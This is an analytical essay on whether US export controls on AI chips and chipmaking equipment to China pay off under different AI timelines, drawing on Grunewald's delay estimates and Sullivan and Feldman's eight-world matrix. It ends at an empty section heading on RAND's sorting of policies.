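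Thompson admitted that his proposal to end the chip ban would "unleash China in terms of AI" and that the equipment ban might still lead to the rise of Chinese toolmakers. In a follow-up, he granted that ending the chip ban might be a mistake. By Barczentewicz's reasoning, the proposal gives up the main benefit of controls in the early scenario. Thompson himself expected AGI soon, but he accepted that loss because he was more worried about Taiwan.

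ICLE also quotes Patel's remark that the restrictions will eventually let China win if AI doesn't make a difference soon. In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, he immediately adds that he believes AI will bring massive changes in the short to medium term. With that addition, the remark supports the controls. Patel thought that cutting off high-tech sales would be "really dumb" in a world of ordinary economic growth, but that if AI transforms society before long, limiting compute is the only way to gain a sizeable advantage over China. He put the turning point loosely at five to ten years, most of which the ICLE brief does not cover. If he is right, controls could still be worthwhile if AGI arrives in the early 2030s.

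All three men expected powerful AI fairly soon. Amodei and Thompson still wanted opposite chip policies, so a better forecast would not have settled their dispute.

### Taiwan and the advice for both scenarios

Thompson worries, and ICLE agrees, that chip controls make a Chinese attack on Taiwan more likely. A war would probably destroy or shut down TSMC's factories, so China has a reason not to attack as long as it needs them. Controls weaken that reason because Chinese companies that are barred from buying TSMC's best chips lose less if the factories stop. Controls also encourage China to make advanced chips at home, after which it may be impossible to restore its dependence on Taiwan. Meanwhile, the United States depends on Taiwan for its AI chips and for many of the ordinary chips in cars and refrigerators.

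Washington could restore TSMC as a supplier by lifting the ban, but it could not undo the growth of a Chinese chip industry. The risk of war could be greatest in the early scenario, where Barczentewicz's comparison otherwise favours controls. According to Thompson, China has held off from war partly because its relative strength grows every year. If the United States were about to gain militarily important AI while China was cut off, China would do better to act sooner.

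It is unclear how much chips contribute to deterrence, and neither Thompson nor Barczentewicz estimates it. Patel shared their concern but noted that a war would also cut China off from imported raw materials, and Lambert added that China would lose export markets. Under the controls, China can also still buy many less advanced Taiwanese chips, so an attack would disrupt that supply. The argument is a good reason to count the risk of war against chip controls, but it doesn't show that this risk outweighs their benefits.

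Barczentewicz ends with advice for both scenarios. Officials should keep the controls flexible, work with allies, and look beyond immediate revenue to long-term market position and the risk to Taiwan. They should also state their forecasts openly and choose measures for checking them. The advice is sensible, but an administration could follow it while either banning all AI chip exports to China or allowing Nvidia to sell its best chips there. Two of the recommendations may also conflict, because it is harder to persuade allies to adopt flexible controls when they have a lot to lose. The Dutch company ASML, for example, made 29% of its 2023 sales in China.

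### The Brookings argument for loosening controls

Eleven months after the ICLE brief, Mark MacCarthy used similar reasoning in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) to defend the decision to license H200 sales. His argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all cognitive tasks.

MacCarthy argues that if superintelligence were a few years away and only the best American chips could produce it, a blockade that delayed China for those years might give the United States a permanent advantage. If superintelligence is not near, he argues, strict controls shut American suppliers out of the high end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place. He also claims that AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and has brought only modest improvements on selected benchmarks.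 A reader could accept the conditional argument and reject this claim, or the reverse.

The conditional claim is weak because superintelligence is harder to reach than AGI, and AGI alone could transform an economy or an army. Less capable systems may matter too. NonZero Newsletter reports that after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model drew attention to AI's cyber capabilities, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued for tighter chip controls because cyber security depends on the American lead in AI. That argument does not depend on superintelligence. MacCarthy was responding to *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman ask about the pace of AI progress, copying and China's intentions, but he relies mainly on the first question.

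MacCarthy also doubts that the controls work. He notes that the Chinese company Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on domestic chips, and that the model's coding abilities are similar to those of American models. If Chinese chips are good enough, the case for controls is weaker on any timeline. But one good model does not show that China has enough chips to run such models on a large scale, which is the concern in the early scenario. Anthropic, by contrast, calls the controls "incredibly successful".

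### Has AI progress plateaued?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks. As of September 2026, its figures showed the best score rising at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. For scale, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored about 10 points higher than the company's o1-mini, released seven months earlier. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 7 points higher than o3 in November 2025, so there was already evidence against a plateau three months before MacCarthy wrote.

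Progress has become faster. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR separately measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Globaia reports that this length reached roughly 17 hours in April 2026, although METR considers its measurements above 16 hours less reliable. METR then estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had about doubled.

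MacCarthy is partly right about scaling. Nearly all the recent rapid progress comes from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this training have improved by only 6 points a year on the Epoch index, so making the older kind of model bigger has been the slower route. But reasoning models use much more compute for each answer. Lambert said that OpenAI's o3 had made 1,000 attempts at each puzzle in one well-known test, at a cost of $5 to $20 per puzzle. The change of method has made chips more valuable, while MacCarthy's argument requires them to become less valuable.

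Doubters can still cite evidence. Epoch AI checked four measures of capability for acceleration and found strong evidence of it in only three. A pair of straight lines fit those three best, which suggests that progress sped up once and then held a steady pace rather than continuing to accelerate. *General capability* challenges the index itself because the size of its points depends on modelling assumptions, just as 15 IQ points need not represent the same difference in intelligence everywhere on the scale. This makes it hard to say that progress doubled, but it gives less support to the claim that progress stopped, since the scores would still be rising on a different scale.

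The commenter Matheus Popst suggests that the acceleration may be temporary, because AI companies are rapidly scaling up new training methods from a very small base. Amodei described this pattern in January 2025, when raising spending on reasoning training from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains and companies were hurrying to spend hundreds of millions. Such cheap gains cannot continue indefinitely. The Epoch trend had not slowed by September 2026, but it could still do so in 2027 or 2028. Naam's finding that OpenAI's models are improving slowly at the company's own research work also counts against the most dramatic forecasts.

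MacCarthy's plateau, then, did not happen. He may still be right that superintelligence is not imminent, because we can't tell from steady progress on a benchmark index how many points away it is.

### Knowing the best policy for each forecast

Suppose both authors are right about which policy suits which forecast. An official who doesn't know which forecast is true still has to choose. Let G be what the United States gains by keeping strict controls instead of loosening them if transformative AI comes early, and L what it loses by keeping them if AI comes late. If *p* is the probability that it comes early, keeping the controls has the higher expected value when

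p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (G + L)

Under minimax regret, the controls are the better choice whenever G is larger than L, whatever the value of *p*. The example below uses invented numbers, including a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years.

| Gain if early (G) | Loss if late (L) | Break-even probability | Expected value favours | Minimax regret favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
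| 9 | 1 | 10% | Keeping controls | Keeping controls |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | Loosening | Keeping controls |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | Loosening | Loosening |

In every row, strict controls are better if AI comes early and worse if it comes late, as Barczentewicz and MacCarthy claim. The right choice still changes from row to row because it depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss, which neither author estimates.

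Barczentewicz recognises that officials must act on incomplete information, but he also writes that the question depends partly on which scenario is most likely. That is a poor guide, because keeping the controls is the better choice in the top row even though the late scenario is four times as likely as the early one. MacCarthy goes further and treats signs that superintelligence is less likely to arrive soon as a reason to loosen the controls now. Had his evidence been sound, it might have lowered an official's estimate of the early scenario's probability from 40% to 20%. That would reverse the choice under expected value in the middle row, where the break-even probability is 25%, but not in the other two.

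The table also leaves out the years between the two scenarios, when it is unclear whether strict controls help or hurt. If AGI arrives in 2031, they help if China is still short of chips and probably hurt otherwise.

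## How long chip and equipment controls take to have an effect

A new export control immediately limits what Chinese companies can buy, but they keep everything they bought before it. The control affects their AI models only from the point when they would have started using the chips or equipment they could not buy. If AGI arrives before that point, the control will have come too late.

David Manheim argued against chip policy partly because of this delay in a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*. He changed his mind about part of his argument after two people who study export controls replied in the comments.

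### Manheim's argument

Manheim argues that if AI capabilities take off soon, the location of the chips is already settled, because policies for building chip factories and power plants take a decade to work and would change little before 2028. If progress is gradual, adding perhaps 1% to 5% a year to economic growth by 2030, companies everywhere will be using the models long before faster growth gives any country a decisive lead. In that case, the countries that use AI most will win, wherever the chips come from.

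He also doubts that controls can stop chips from crossing borders. AI chips are a form of capital, and capital moves to where it earns most. A ban acts like a large tax, so smuggling will continue as long as it is profitable. Cheap power could also make up for inefficient chips, because a chip that needs four times as much electricity for the same work costs no more to run where electricity costs a quarter as much. But that calculation covers only the electricity bill, and cheap power does not help a company that cannot get enough chips.

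The argument about short timelines is also incomplete. It concerns where companies make chips, which changes slowly because factories take years to build, but a ban on selling finished chips does not have to wait for new factories.

### The replies by Wildeford and Grunewald

Peter Wildeford, the commenter Manheim calls Peter, works on export control policy. He objects to treating timelines as simply short or long. He thinks China could largely catch up in chipmaking after 2035 but is much less likely to do so earlier, so controls matter a great deal if powerful AI arrives between 2025 and 2035. He also thinks Manheim is wrong to separate owning chips from using AI, because the United States could run ten times as many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) as China if it had ten times the compute and equally good models. If AI also speeds up AI research, a lead of two or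 three years in compute could be decisive.

Manheim compared chip controls to the sanctions on Russian oil, which did not stop Russia from selling oil. Wildeford replies that Russia had to sell it for about $15 to $20 a barrel less than the benchmark price in 2024 and 2025, so a control can do damage even if it is partly evaded. Some of his other evidence is out of date. He wrote that DeepSeek had tried all year to train a model on Huawei chips without success, but by February 2026 Zhipu had built GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips. His argument about the number of chips has held up better than his argument about their quality.

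Erich Grunewald points out that controls on different products take different amounts of time to work. His estimates of these times are for rules adopted in 2025.

| What the rule restricts | Steps before it affects Chinese AI models | Effect begins |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | 6–12 months to buy and install the chips, then 6–18 months to develop a model on them | About 2027 |
| High-bandwidth memory and chip design software | Fewer or worse Chinese chips, then weaker models | Between 2027 and 2030 |
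| Chipmaking equipment | Lower chip output by the late 2020s, then 1–2 years until models feel it | About 2030 |

The steps for finished chips take 12 to 30 months in total, so 2027 is roughly the middle of a range. A shortage would limit how much existing models can be run sooner than that, since running them requires only installed chips.

### What Manheim conceded

Manheim accepted these dates. He also agreed that dividing timelines into short and long was an oversimplification, and that in the middle cases it matters a lot which companies have the technical lead. He had first assumed that Chinese companies could rent whatever compute they could not buy. Grunewald answered that leading developers generally prefer to own their chips or have exclusive use of them, that Chinese privacy law makes foreign data centres harder to use, and that the US government could cut off most rented access.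 Manheim said this had changed his view substantially, and he added a note at the top of his post saying that chip export controls probably would matter, although policies about where to make chips still would not. BIS has since moved towards restricting rented access with its rule of November 2026.

Manheim did not concede that equipment controls help if AGI comes soon. Grunewald had cited forecasts that superhuman coders would arrive in 2029 and in the early 2030s to show that a rule taking effect around 2030 could still be relevant. Manheim replied that people with such forecasts expect events to be well under way by 2030. Kokotajlo's timeline has since become shorter, which strengthens Manheim's reply.

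Manheim still expected Chinese investment to "swamp western production" if AI takes off after 2035. He also continued to doubt that chip controls are worthwhile if timelines are very short. In that case, he thinks the most important task is global cooperation to keep people from losing control of AI, and that fights over hardware make this cooperation harder.

Wildeford argued the opposite in a separate comment. He said China will agree to a joint pause in AI development only if it would otherwise be losing the race, so the United States should give up its compute advantage only as part of a deal. Neither man offers evidence of how Beijing would respond. Wildeford's argument also assumes that Washington would trade the controls away, which would be harder if Congress had written them into law.

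### Design time, construction time and spending

Grunewald and Manheim disagreed partly about how long it takes to design chips and build factories. Grunewald thought that designing an AI chip takes one and a half to two years, and that building a factory takes two to three years in Taiwan or four in Arizona. If so, a policy adopted now could shift each country's share of the world's compute within five or six years. Manheim replied that TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and took five years to start making chips there. He also thought that two years covers only the last part of chip design. Nvidia had already published plans for its Feynman chips, due in late 2028, and he took this to mean that the chips would need at least three more years of work.

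Manheim and Grunewald were partly measuring different things. Manheim counts from the announcement of a factory and from the first plans for a chip, while Grunewald's figures seem to cover construction and the later stages of design, so both sets of numbers could be right. The difference matters a lot to a government that wants new factories, but less to one trying to block another country's. Machines account for 70% to 80% of the cost of an advanced chip factory, according to McGuire's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Protecting the Foundation*. Companies install most of them late in construction, so a ban on selling them can also disrupt factories that are already half-built.

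The delay also depends on how soon Chinese factories will need the banned machine. When the Netherlands barred sales of extreme-ultraviolet scanners in 2019, SMIC was just starting to make 14-nanometre chips (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips), which do not require such scanners. Grunewald says the ban was clearly limiting SMIC by 2023, four years later. Adding the one or two years he allows for the effect to reach AI models gives a delay of five or six years, close to his estimate for new equipment rules.

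A ban on the older deep-ultraviolet scanners that Chinese factories already use could work faster, because it would affect chips they are making now. But China has prepared for one. McGuire says it bought 90 of these machines from ASML in 2024, more than four years' worth at the 2021 and 2022 rate of 15 to 20 a year. He thinks a ban on servicing could hurt more, since China probably could not keep the machines running without ASML's help, but he does not estimate how long they would last. McGuire advocates tighter controls, so he has reason to stress China's dependence on foreign suppliers.

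Grunewald and Manheim also disagreed about investment in chipmaking. Grunewald cited an industry forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, against about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined. Manheim accepted that the West was ahead but expected this to change over a decade, because the Chinese government is willing to subsidise the industry and can wait longer for results.

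Grunewald's figure for China is plausible. McGuire reports that in 2024 the three leading American toolmakers sold China more than $20 billion of equipment, ASML more than $11.5 billion and Japan's Tokyo Electron more than $5.5 billion. These five foreign companies together sold China over $37 billion of equipment, so most of China's spending went to machines that the United States and its allies could refuse to sell. Without those machines, China could not outproduce other countries by spending more until its own toolmakers improved.

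Chinese toolmakers are gaining market share in China, but their best machines are still far behind foreign ones. McGuire estimates that a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004.

### Which new controls would come in time

Suppose a government adopts a control in year Y, the control takes L years to affect AI models, and AGI arrives in year T. For the control to matter when AGI arrives, it must have started to work by then:

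Y + L ≤ T

China must also still need the item. If R is the year in which domestic supply replaces it, the full condition is

Y + L ≤ T < R

Grunewald's dates imply that the delay L is about two years for chip controls and five for equipment controls. Chip controls adopted in December 2026 would then begin to affect Chinese models around the end of 2028, and equipment controls adopted at the same time would do so around the end of 2031.

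| AGI arrives in | Chip rule adopted in December 2026 | Equipment rule adopted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | In time to limit the running of models, perhaps too late to limit training | About three years too late |
| 2032 | In time, if China is still short of good chips | In time by about a year, and China probably still needs the best foreign machines |
| 2041 | In time, but China may well make enough chips of its own | In time, but China may well make the machines itself |

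In 2028, whether a chip rule would have begun to affect newly trained models depends on the month. With a delay of 12 to 30 months, that effect would begin between December 2027 and June 2029. The rule would affect the running of models by the end of 2027. An equipment rule would take effect too late for 2028 even if Grunewald's estimate were two years too long, unless it included a faster measure, such as a ban on servicing.

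If advanced AI arrives in 2032, the chip rule has plenty of time to take effect. McGuire says that in late 2025 China's best AI chip was a fifth as powerful as the best American one, and that the published plans of Huawei and Nvidia imply a gap of 25 to 1 by the end of 2027. The companies may not meet those plans, which also don't show how many chips each will make. The equipment rule has much less time to spare, because it would take effect too late if the delay were seven years instead of five.

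China probably won't have replaced the best foreign lithography machines with its own by 2032. In late 2024, ASML's chief executive said China was 10 to 15 years from matching his company's most advanced technology, which would mean 2034 to 2039. Grunewald expects China to lack extreme-ultraviolet machines until at least 2030 and plausibly well into the 2030s. He points out that SMEE, which China set up 23 years earlier to make lithography machines, had not yet produced even an advanced deep-ultraviolet machine.

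By 2041, even the end of the ASML range has passed, so the delays no longer matter and the effect of controls depends on how far China has got. Grunewald thinks controls could still affect China's access to compute in the 2040s, while Manheim expects Chinese factories to be well ahead. Wildeford expects China to have largely caught up in chipmaking but suggests that an earlier advantage might last. That is possible if American companies use the extra compute to build better AI and chips during the 2030s, but he does not estimate how likely it is.

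The replacement date also depends on policy, since chip controls encourage China to make its own chips and equipment controls make that harder. An equipment rule that takes effect too late to matter in 2028 could therefore keep a chip rule useful in 2032. Thompson would keep only the equipment controls and let China buy the chips, so he gives up this benefit.

A control that takes effect in time may still achieve little, because China keeps the chips it already has. Suppose China has 100 units of compute and would add 100 a year, and a ban halves the additions. After one year, it has 150 units instead of 200, a shortfall of 25%. After four years, it has 300 instead of 500, a shortfall of 40%. These numbers are invented, but the shortfall from any ban that leaves existing chips in place will grow over time, at least until domestic supply catches up.

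### Keeping and lifting old controls

The controls already in force have had years to work. The ban on extreme-ultraviolet scanners dates from 2019, and BIS's first chip rules date from 2022. Even with a six-year delay, the scanner ban would satisfy the first condition for an arrival in 2028, but a new equipment rule would not. Manheim's point that it is too late is therefore a reason to expect little from new equipment controls, but it doesn't support removing old ones.

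Removing a chip control can have an effect within months, since Chinese companies need only buy and install the chips. Nvidia's H200 sales to China were under way within a year of President Trump's decision to allow them. Grunewald estimates that buying and installing chips takes 6 to 12 months, so if Washington allowed sales in December 2026, the chips could be running Chinese models by the end of 2027. Companies that have waited years may also order far more than they would normally buy in a year, as long as Nvidia can supply it. Nothing similar would speed up the effect of a new ban, because a ban cannot remove chips already in Chinese data centres.

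Lifting an equipment control takes much longer to help China than lifting a chip control. A factory has to install the new machines and learn to use them effectively before it can make many more chips, so the change might not reach Chinese AI models until the early 2030s. Spare parts and servicing are an exception, because they could quickly improve production on machines that China already has.

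This makes the H200 decision riskier in short timelines than if chips took five years to have an effect. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing the next day, McGuire called the decision a "sea change" in American technology policy. The Brookings defence of it depends on superintelligence not being imminent. If superintelligence is imminent, the chips will have reached China early enough to matter.

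Wildeford also argues for keeping the old controls because their main diplomatic damage is already done, and China would not forgive the United States if it eased them now. He is probably right that relations would not simply recover. But the commercial costs continue for as long as the controls last, and easing them could reduce those costs even if relations with Beijing did not improve.

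## The Sullivan and Feldman matrix of eight possible worlds

Delays determine when a chip control starts to work. How much the control achieves also depends on how easily China can copy American advances and how hard it tries to reach the frontier. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman combine these two questions with the usual one about AI progress in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 and reposted on the website Kritik Bakis. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser and had a leading part in creating the chip controls. Feldman is a Yale law student who used to build AI systems for the US government.

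Sullivan and Feldman do not forecast which answers are right. They object that people who give confident advice about AI have usually assumed some answers without saying so. If those assumptions are false, following the advice will waste money and could lose the United States its lead.

### Three questions about AI and China

Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will plateau for a long time or progress to superintelligence, which they define as AI that far outpaces humans and can keep improving itself. The alternative to superintelligence is "bounded and jagged" AI, which reaches a limit, at least for a while, and may do much better at mathematics or coding than at tasks that need judgement. It could still matter a great deal to science, business and armies. AGI that did most jobs as well as a person but could not improve itself would fit neither description well.

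They also ask how easy it is to catch up with someone else's breakthrough. A rival might steal a model's weights, find ways to train on older hardware, or use distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. Catching up is hard if the rival also needs chips, data, skilled people and know-how that it cannot copy quickly.

Their remaining question is whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI or focusing on using AI widely, expecting that it can imitate American breakthroughs later. Each of the three questions has two possible answers, so there are eight combinations, which they call worlds.

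| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What they say about export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten them to the limits of enforceability, at every layer of the chip supply chain and together with allies |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Nothing, though the United States should protect its compute |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Chip controls are essentially useless if China has a viable alternative to American computing technology, and otherwise useful for buying time |
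| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Nothing, though the United States could try to block others from the frontier |
| Five | Plateau | Hard | Racing | Still valuable for slowing China, but they should not hinder the spread of American AI abroad |
| Six | Plateau | Hard | Not racing | Nothing, though critical parts of American AI should stay at home |
| Seven | Plateau | Easy | Racing | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful to the spread of American AI |
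| Eight | Plateau | Easy | Not racing | Nothing |

Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls only in the four worlds where China is racing. This leaves a gap, because China will still have any chips it bought while it was not racing if it later decides to race. In World Two, they expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence first. A ban adopted at that point would be late, so there is a case for chip controls even in World Two. The case is weaker than in World One, because controls that make imitation harder also give China a reason to race rather than wait.

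### How much depends on catching up

An official can't decide whether to impose controls just by judging whether superintelligence is likely, because controls are valuable in World Five, where it never comes, and may be useless in World Three, where it does. MacCarthy's Brookings article, the most direct published reply to Sullivan and Feldman, relies mainly on the claim that superintelligence is distant. Under their matrix, he would also need to show that China can easily catch up.

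A small calculation shows how the two questions interact. Suppose China is racing, and score how much better strict controls are for the United States than loose ones: 10 in World One, 3 in World Five, 1 in World Three and −4 in World Seven. The numbers are invented, but they follow the order in the table, with the extreme case for World Seven. Let *p* be the probability of superintelligence and *q* the probability that catching up is hard, and assume for now that the two are unrelated. The expected advantage of strict controls is

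q × [10p + 3(1 − p)] + (1 − q) × [p − 4(1 − p)]

This is above zero when

q > (4 − 5p) ÷ (7 + 2p)

| Probability of superintelligence | Strict controls are better if the chance that catching up is hard exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 57% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 40% | 26% |
| 60% | 12% |

With these scores, an official who is certain that AI will plateau should still keep strict controls if she thinks there is a 60% chance that catching up is hard. Two officials who put the chance of superintelligence at 20% and 60% would choose the same policy if both thought there was a 50% chance that catching up is hard. But if both put the chance of superintelligence at 20%, they would choose differently if one thought there was a 30% chance that catching up is hard and the other thought it was 50%.

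However, the two probabilities are probably related. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, considers a future in which advanced models still require huge amounts of energy, compute and capital, and AI can speed up AI development. The gap between leaders and followers could then widen until countries such as India and Japan could never close it. He counts China among the leaders, but the same could happen to China if it fell far enough behind. World One would then be more likely, and World Three less likely, than if the two probabilities were independent.

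### Copying models and getting chips

Sullivan and Feldman say that controls in World Three depend on why catching up is easy. They should have said the same of World Seven, because anyone who copies a model still needs chips to run it.

Sullivan's own interviews support this distinction. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (February 2026), he said that American developers consider distillation a big problem, because Chinese companies can study a newly released model and soon produce something fairly close to it. He called a future in which catching up is easy "totally credible". He also said that computing power was the most important ingredient in AI's future and the one thing China lacked. These claims are compatible if China can copy models but can't get enough chips.

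Sullivan gave an example a month earlier, in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. Before President Trump allowed H200 sales, China struggled to build data centres abroad because it could not make enough chips. With American chips, Sullivan said, companies such as Alibaba and Tencent could offer Chinese models to the rest of the world.

If he is right, chip controls could be quite useful in World Seven, where the United States and China compete over whose AI spreads. He and Feldman say the controls would achieve less there because China could get round them by quickly replicating American technology. But China would also have to replicate the chips in large numbers. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance and China 15%. Chen Jing, a Chinese analyst quoted by Tao in November 2026, says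 that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already do much of the work of running models. Another Chinese analyst, Xiang Ligang, says China has expanded its capacity to make mainstream chips but still lacks the most advanced lithography machines. Neither statement shows how soon China will have enough chips to serve foreign customers on a large scale.

Sullivan and Feldman recognise that a model may be easy to copy while the hardware behind it is not, but they combine both into one dimension with only two possible values. An official deciding on chip controls would do better to ask separately how soon China can copy a model and how soon it can obtain enough compute to use it.

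### Choosing a base case and hedging

In their procedure, officials start with a base case, the world they think most likely, and ask whether a proposed policy makes sense there. Next, they look for ways to prevent or soften the worst outcomes in the worlds where the United States is most exposed, such as World One, even if they consider those worlds unlikely. Then they hedge by fitting policy to the base case while making sure it can cope with the most difficult worlds. To do this, they ask which policies work in several worlds, which the government could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case turned out to be false.

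Sullivan and Feldman also want a plan ready for each world. The National Security Council would test policies against all eight worlds, and intelligence agencies would watch for changes in the pace of AI progress, the speed of imitation and Chinese investment.

The base case can be a weak starting point, because even the most likely of the eight worlds may be improbable. If an official is 60% confident in her answer to each question, and the answers are independent, her most likely world has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Most of the procedure's value must therefore come from hedging.

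Minimax regret doesn't use a base case. With the invented scores above, the largest regret is 4 for strict controls, in World Seven, and 10 for loose ones, in World One, so the rule favours strict controls. If the official is sure that AI will plateau and drops the two worlds with superintelligence, the largest regret is still 4 for strict controls but falls to 3 for loose ones, so the rule favours loosening. The choice therefore depends on whether World One is included. Sullivan and Feldman want officials to guard against that world even if it is unlikely, but they don't say how unlikely a world must be before officials can ignore it.

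Their concern with the worst worlds is closer to minimax regret than to maximin, because they ask what the government can do to improve the outcome. World Three could be terrible for the United States, but if China has its own supply of good chips, chip controls would hardly change the outcome. The danger is then a reason to strengthen cyber defences instead.

The procedure has more in common with robust decision making, which also favours policies that work in many futures and can be adapted as new evidence appears. But robust decision making starts with a policy, whereas Sullivan and Feldman start with a world and describe what would suit it. They never test a single policy, such as the current rules, in all eight worlds. Their yes-or-no answers could also hide cases in which a policy would fail. They acknowledge that each answer is a matter of degree and advise officials to think in probabilities,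 but they don't provide any.

That is understandable in a magazine article meant to expose hidden assumptions, and the matrix does this well for some disputes. Amodei assumes something like World One when he argues for strict controls, so a critic can see which assumptions to attack. The matrix is less helpful with Thompson, who expected AGI soon but still wanted to sell China the chips because his main worry was Taiwan. None of the three questions covers the risk of war there, although Sullivan and Feldman say others can add questions.

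Without payoffs, an official told to hedge also can't tell whether to sell H200s. Refusing to sell them hedges against World One, while selling them hedges against the extreme version of World Seven. Preferring reversible policies doesn't settle the choice either, because both options can have irreversible effects.

### When superintelligence arrives

World One includes superintelligence arriving in either 2028 or 2040, and Sullivan and Feldman give the same advice for both, though its effects would be very different. By Grunewald's estimates, new equipment controls would come too late for 2028, and by 2040 China might no longer need foreign machines.

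Keeping a plan ready also has a timing problem. The plan for World One would include equipment controls, which take about five years to affect Chinese models, and few signs of superintelligence will be clear that far ahead. An official who waits for evidence as strong as METR's report of November 2026 may still have time to ban chip sales, but probably not to make new equipment controls work. For those controls to help in an early World One, the government would have to adopt them while it still thinks another world is more likely.

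On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025, Sullivan said the government had to plan for the "distinct possibility" of transformative AI within a couple of years. Well-informed people disagreed, so he did not think it was certain to come by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if making models larger keeps improving them at the expected rate.

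Dates would be easy to add to the matrix. Replacing the question about superintelligence with a choice of short, medium or long timelines would give 12 worlds instead of eight. World One would then split into an early version, where finished chips are nearly all that matters, and a later one, where equipment controls have time to work.

Whether catching up counts as easy or hard also depends partly on how fast AI is improving. By the standards of most industries, a Chinese developer that is always nine months behind has caught up easily. But those nine months could be decisive if AI is improving itself quickly, and might hardly matter if progress has plateaued.

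### Controls that change the world they are meant for

A table of regrets holds the scenario fixed and varies the policy, which works for the farmer because the choice of crop does not affect the weather. But Sullivan and Feldman admit that the United States can make catching up harder or easier, particularly by tightening or loosening export controls.

Suppose AI has reached a plateau, China is racing, and catching up would take it 24 months under strict controls and 12 under loose ones. Suppose also that catching up counts as hard if it takes more than 18 months. An official choosing between the two policies then has to compare strict controls in World Five, where catching up is hard, with loose controls in World Seven, where it is easy. If she instead takes World Seven as her base case, she will conclude that controls achieve little and relax them, which will make catching up as easy as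 she had assumed.

Over a longer period, controls could have the opposite effect, because they encourage indigenisation. How much they add to Beijing's existing policy is disputed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that China planned to replace foreign suppliers long before the limits on AI chips, and that the government had signalled it would make companies keep using Huawei's products even after the H200 decision, with foreign chips filling the gaps. That suggests selling chips would not stop indigenisation, but it might slow it, since an analyst quoted by Tao thinks a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to Chinese chips.

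An analyst can avoid this problem by estimating how long China would need to catch up under each policy. The uncertain factors would then be things Washington does not control, such as how productive Chinese chip engineers are.

Controls also make it harder to tell whether China is racing. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese developers lack capital and can't buy the best American chips, so their lower spending could reflect those limits rather than a decision not to race. Washington could therefore mistake this for a lack of interest in frontier AI and loosen controls on a country that is trying to race.

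"Racing" can mean several things, too. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre describe at least five AI races between the United States and China, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations and the wider economy, and to shape the world's AI technology. Their list, published in July 2025 before the matrix appeared, is a good reason to doubt that the matrix's single yes-or-no question about China is enough. For example, a Chinese army that wants to use AI widely needs chips even if no Chinese company is trying to build superintelligence.

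### Sullivan's reaction to the H200 decision

Sullivan was much more certain about the H200 decision than the matrix would suggest. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he told the New York Times that it was "nuts". In early January 2026, about three weeks before the Foreign Affairs article appeared, he told The Verge that the sales were "just a gift to China" and that he could see no way they would not help China.

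This fits his framework only if China lacks a good alternative to American chips. Officials who favoured the sale thought China had one. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the discussions, who said President Trump saw less risk in the sale because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing said the H200 was six times better than the best chip available to China, and that China had no plans to match it for two years. They may be measuring different things, since a company can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them into one system. They still disagree about how far China has caught up, and a better forecast of when AGI will arrive would not resolve that.

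Sullivan also told The Verge that controls would not hurt American companies in the long run because demand elsewhere was so strong. Nvidia had warned in 2022 that the controls would cost it a lot of money. He believed its market value was then below $400 billion, and three years later it was several trillion dollars. Nvidia prospered under the controls, but these figures don't show how much more it would have earned without them.

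Sullivan was less prepared for a change in American policy. In 2022, he organised a White House planning exercise on how an AI race with China might develop, including the possible arrival of AGI. The results are classified, but he told The Verge that the participants had assumed the export controls would continue, and that this may have been "a failure of imagination". His assumption was reasonable then. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he says he expected President Trump to keep the controls because the first Trump administration had begun the approach by trying to stop China from getting ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines.

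The 2026 matrix has the same gap, because none of its three questions is about what later American governments will do. An official setting policy today can't control the next president's decisions any more than Beijing's. The problem is greatest for controls that work slowly. If Grunewald's estimates are right, an equipment rule adopted in December 2026 would have to stay in force for almost three years after President Trump's term ends before it affected Chinese models.

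## RAND's sorting of policies by their dependence on timelines

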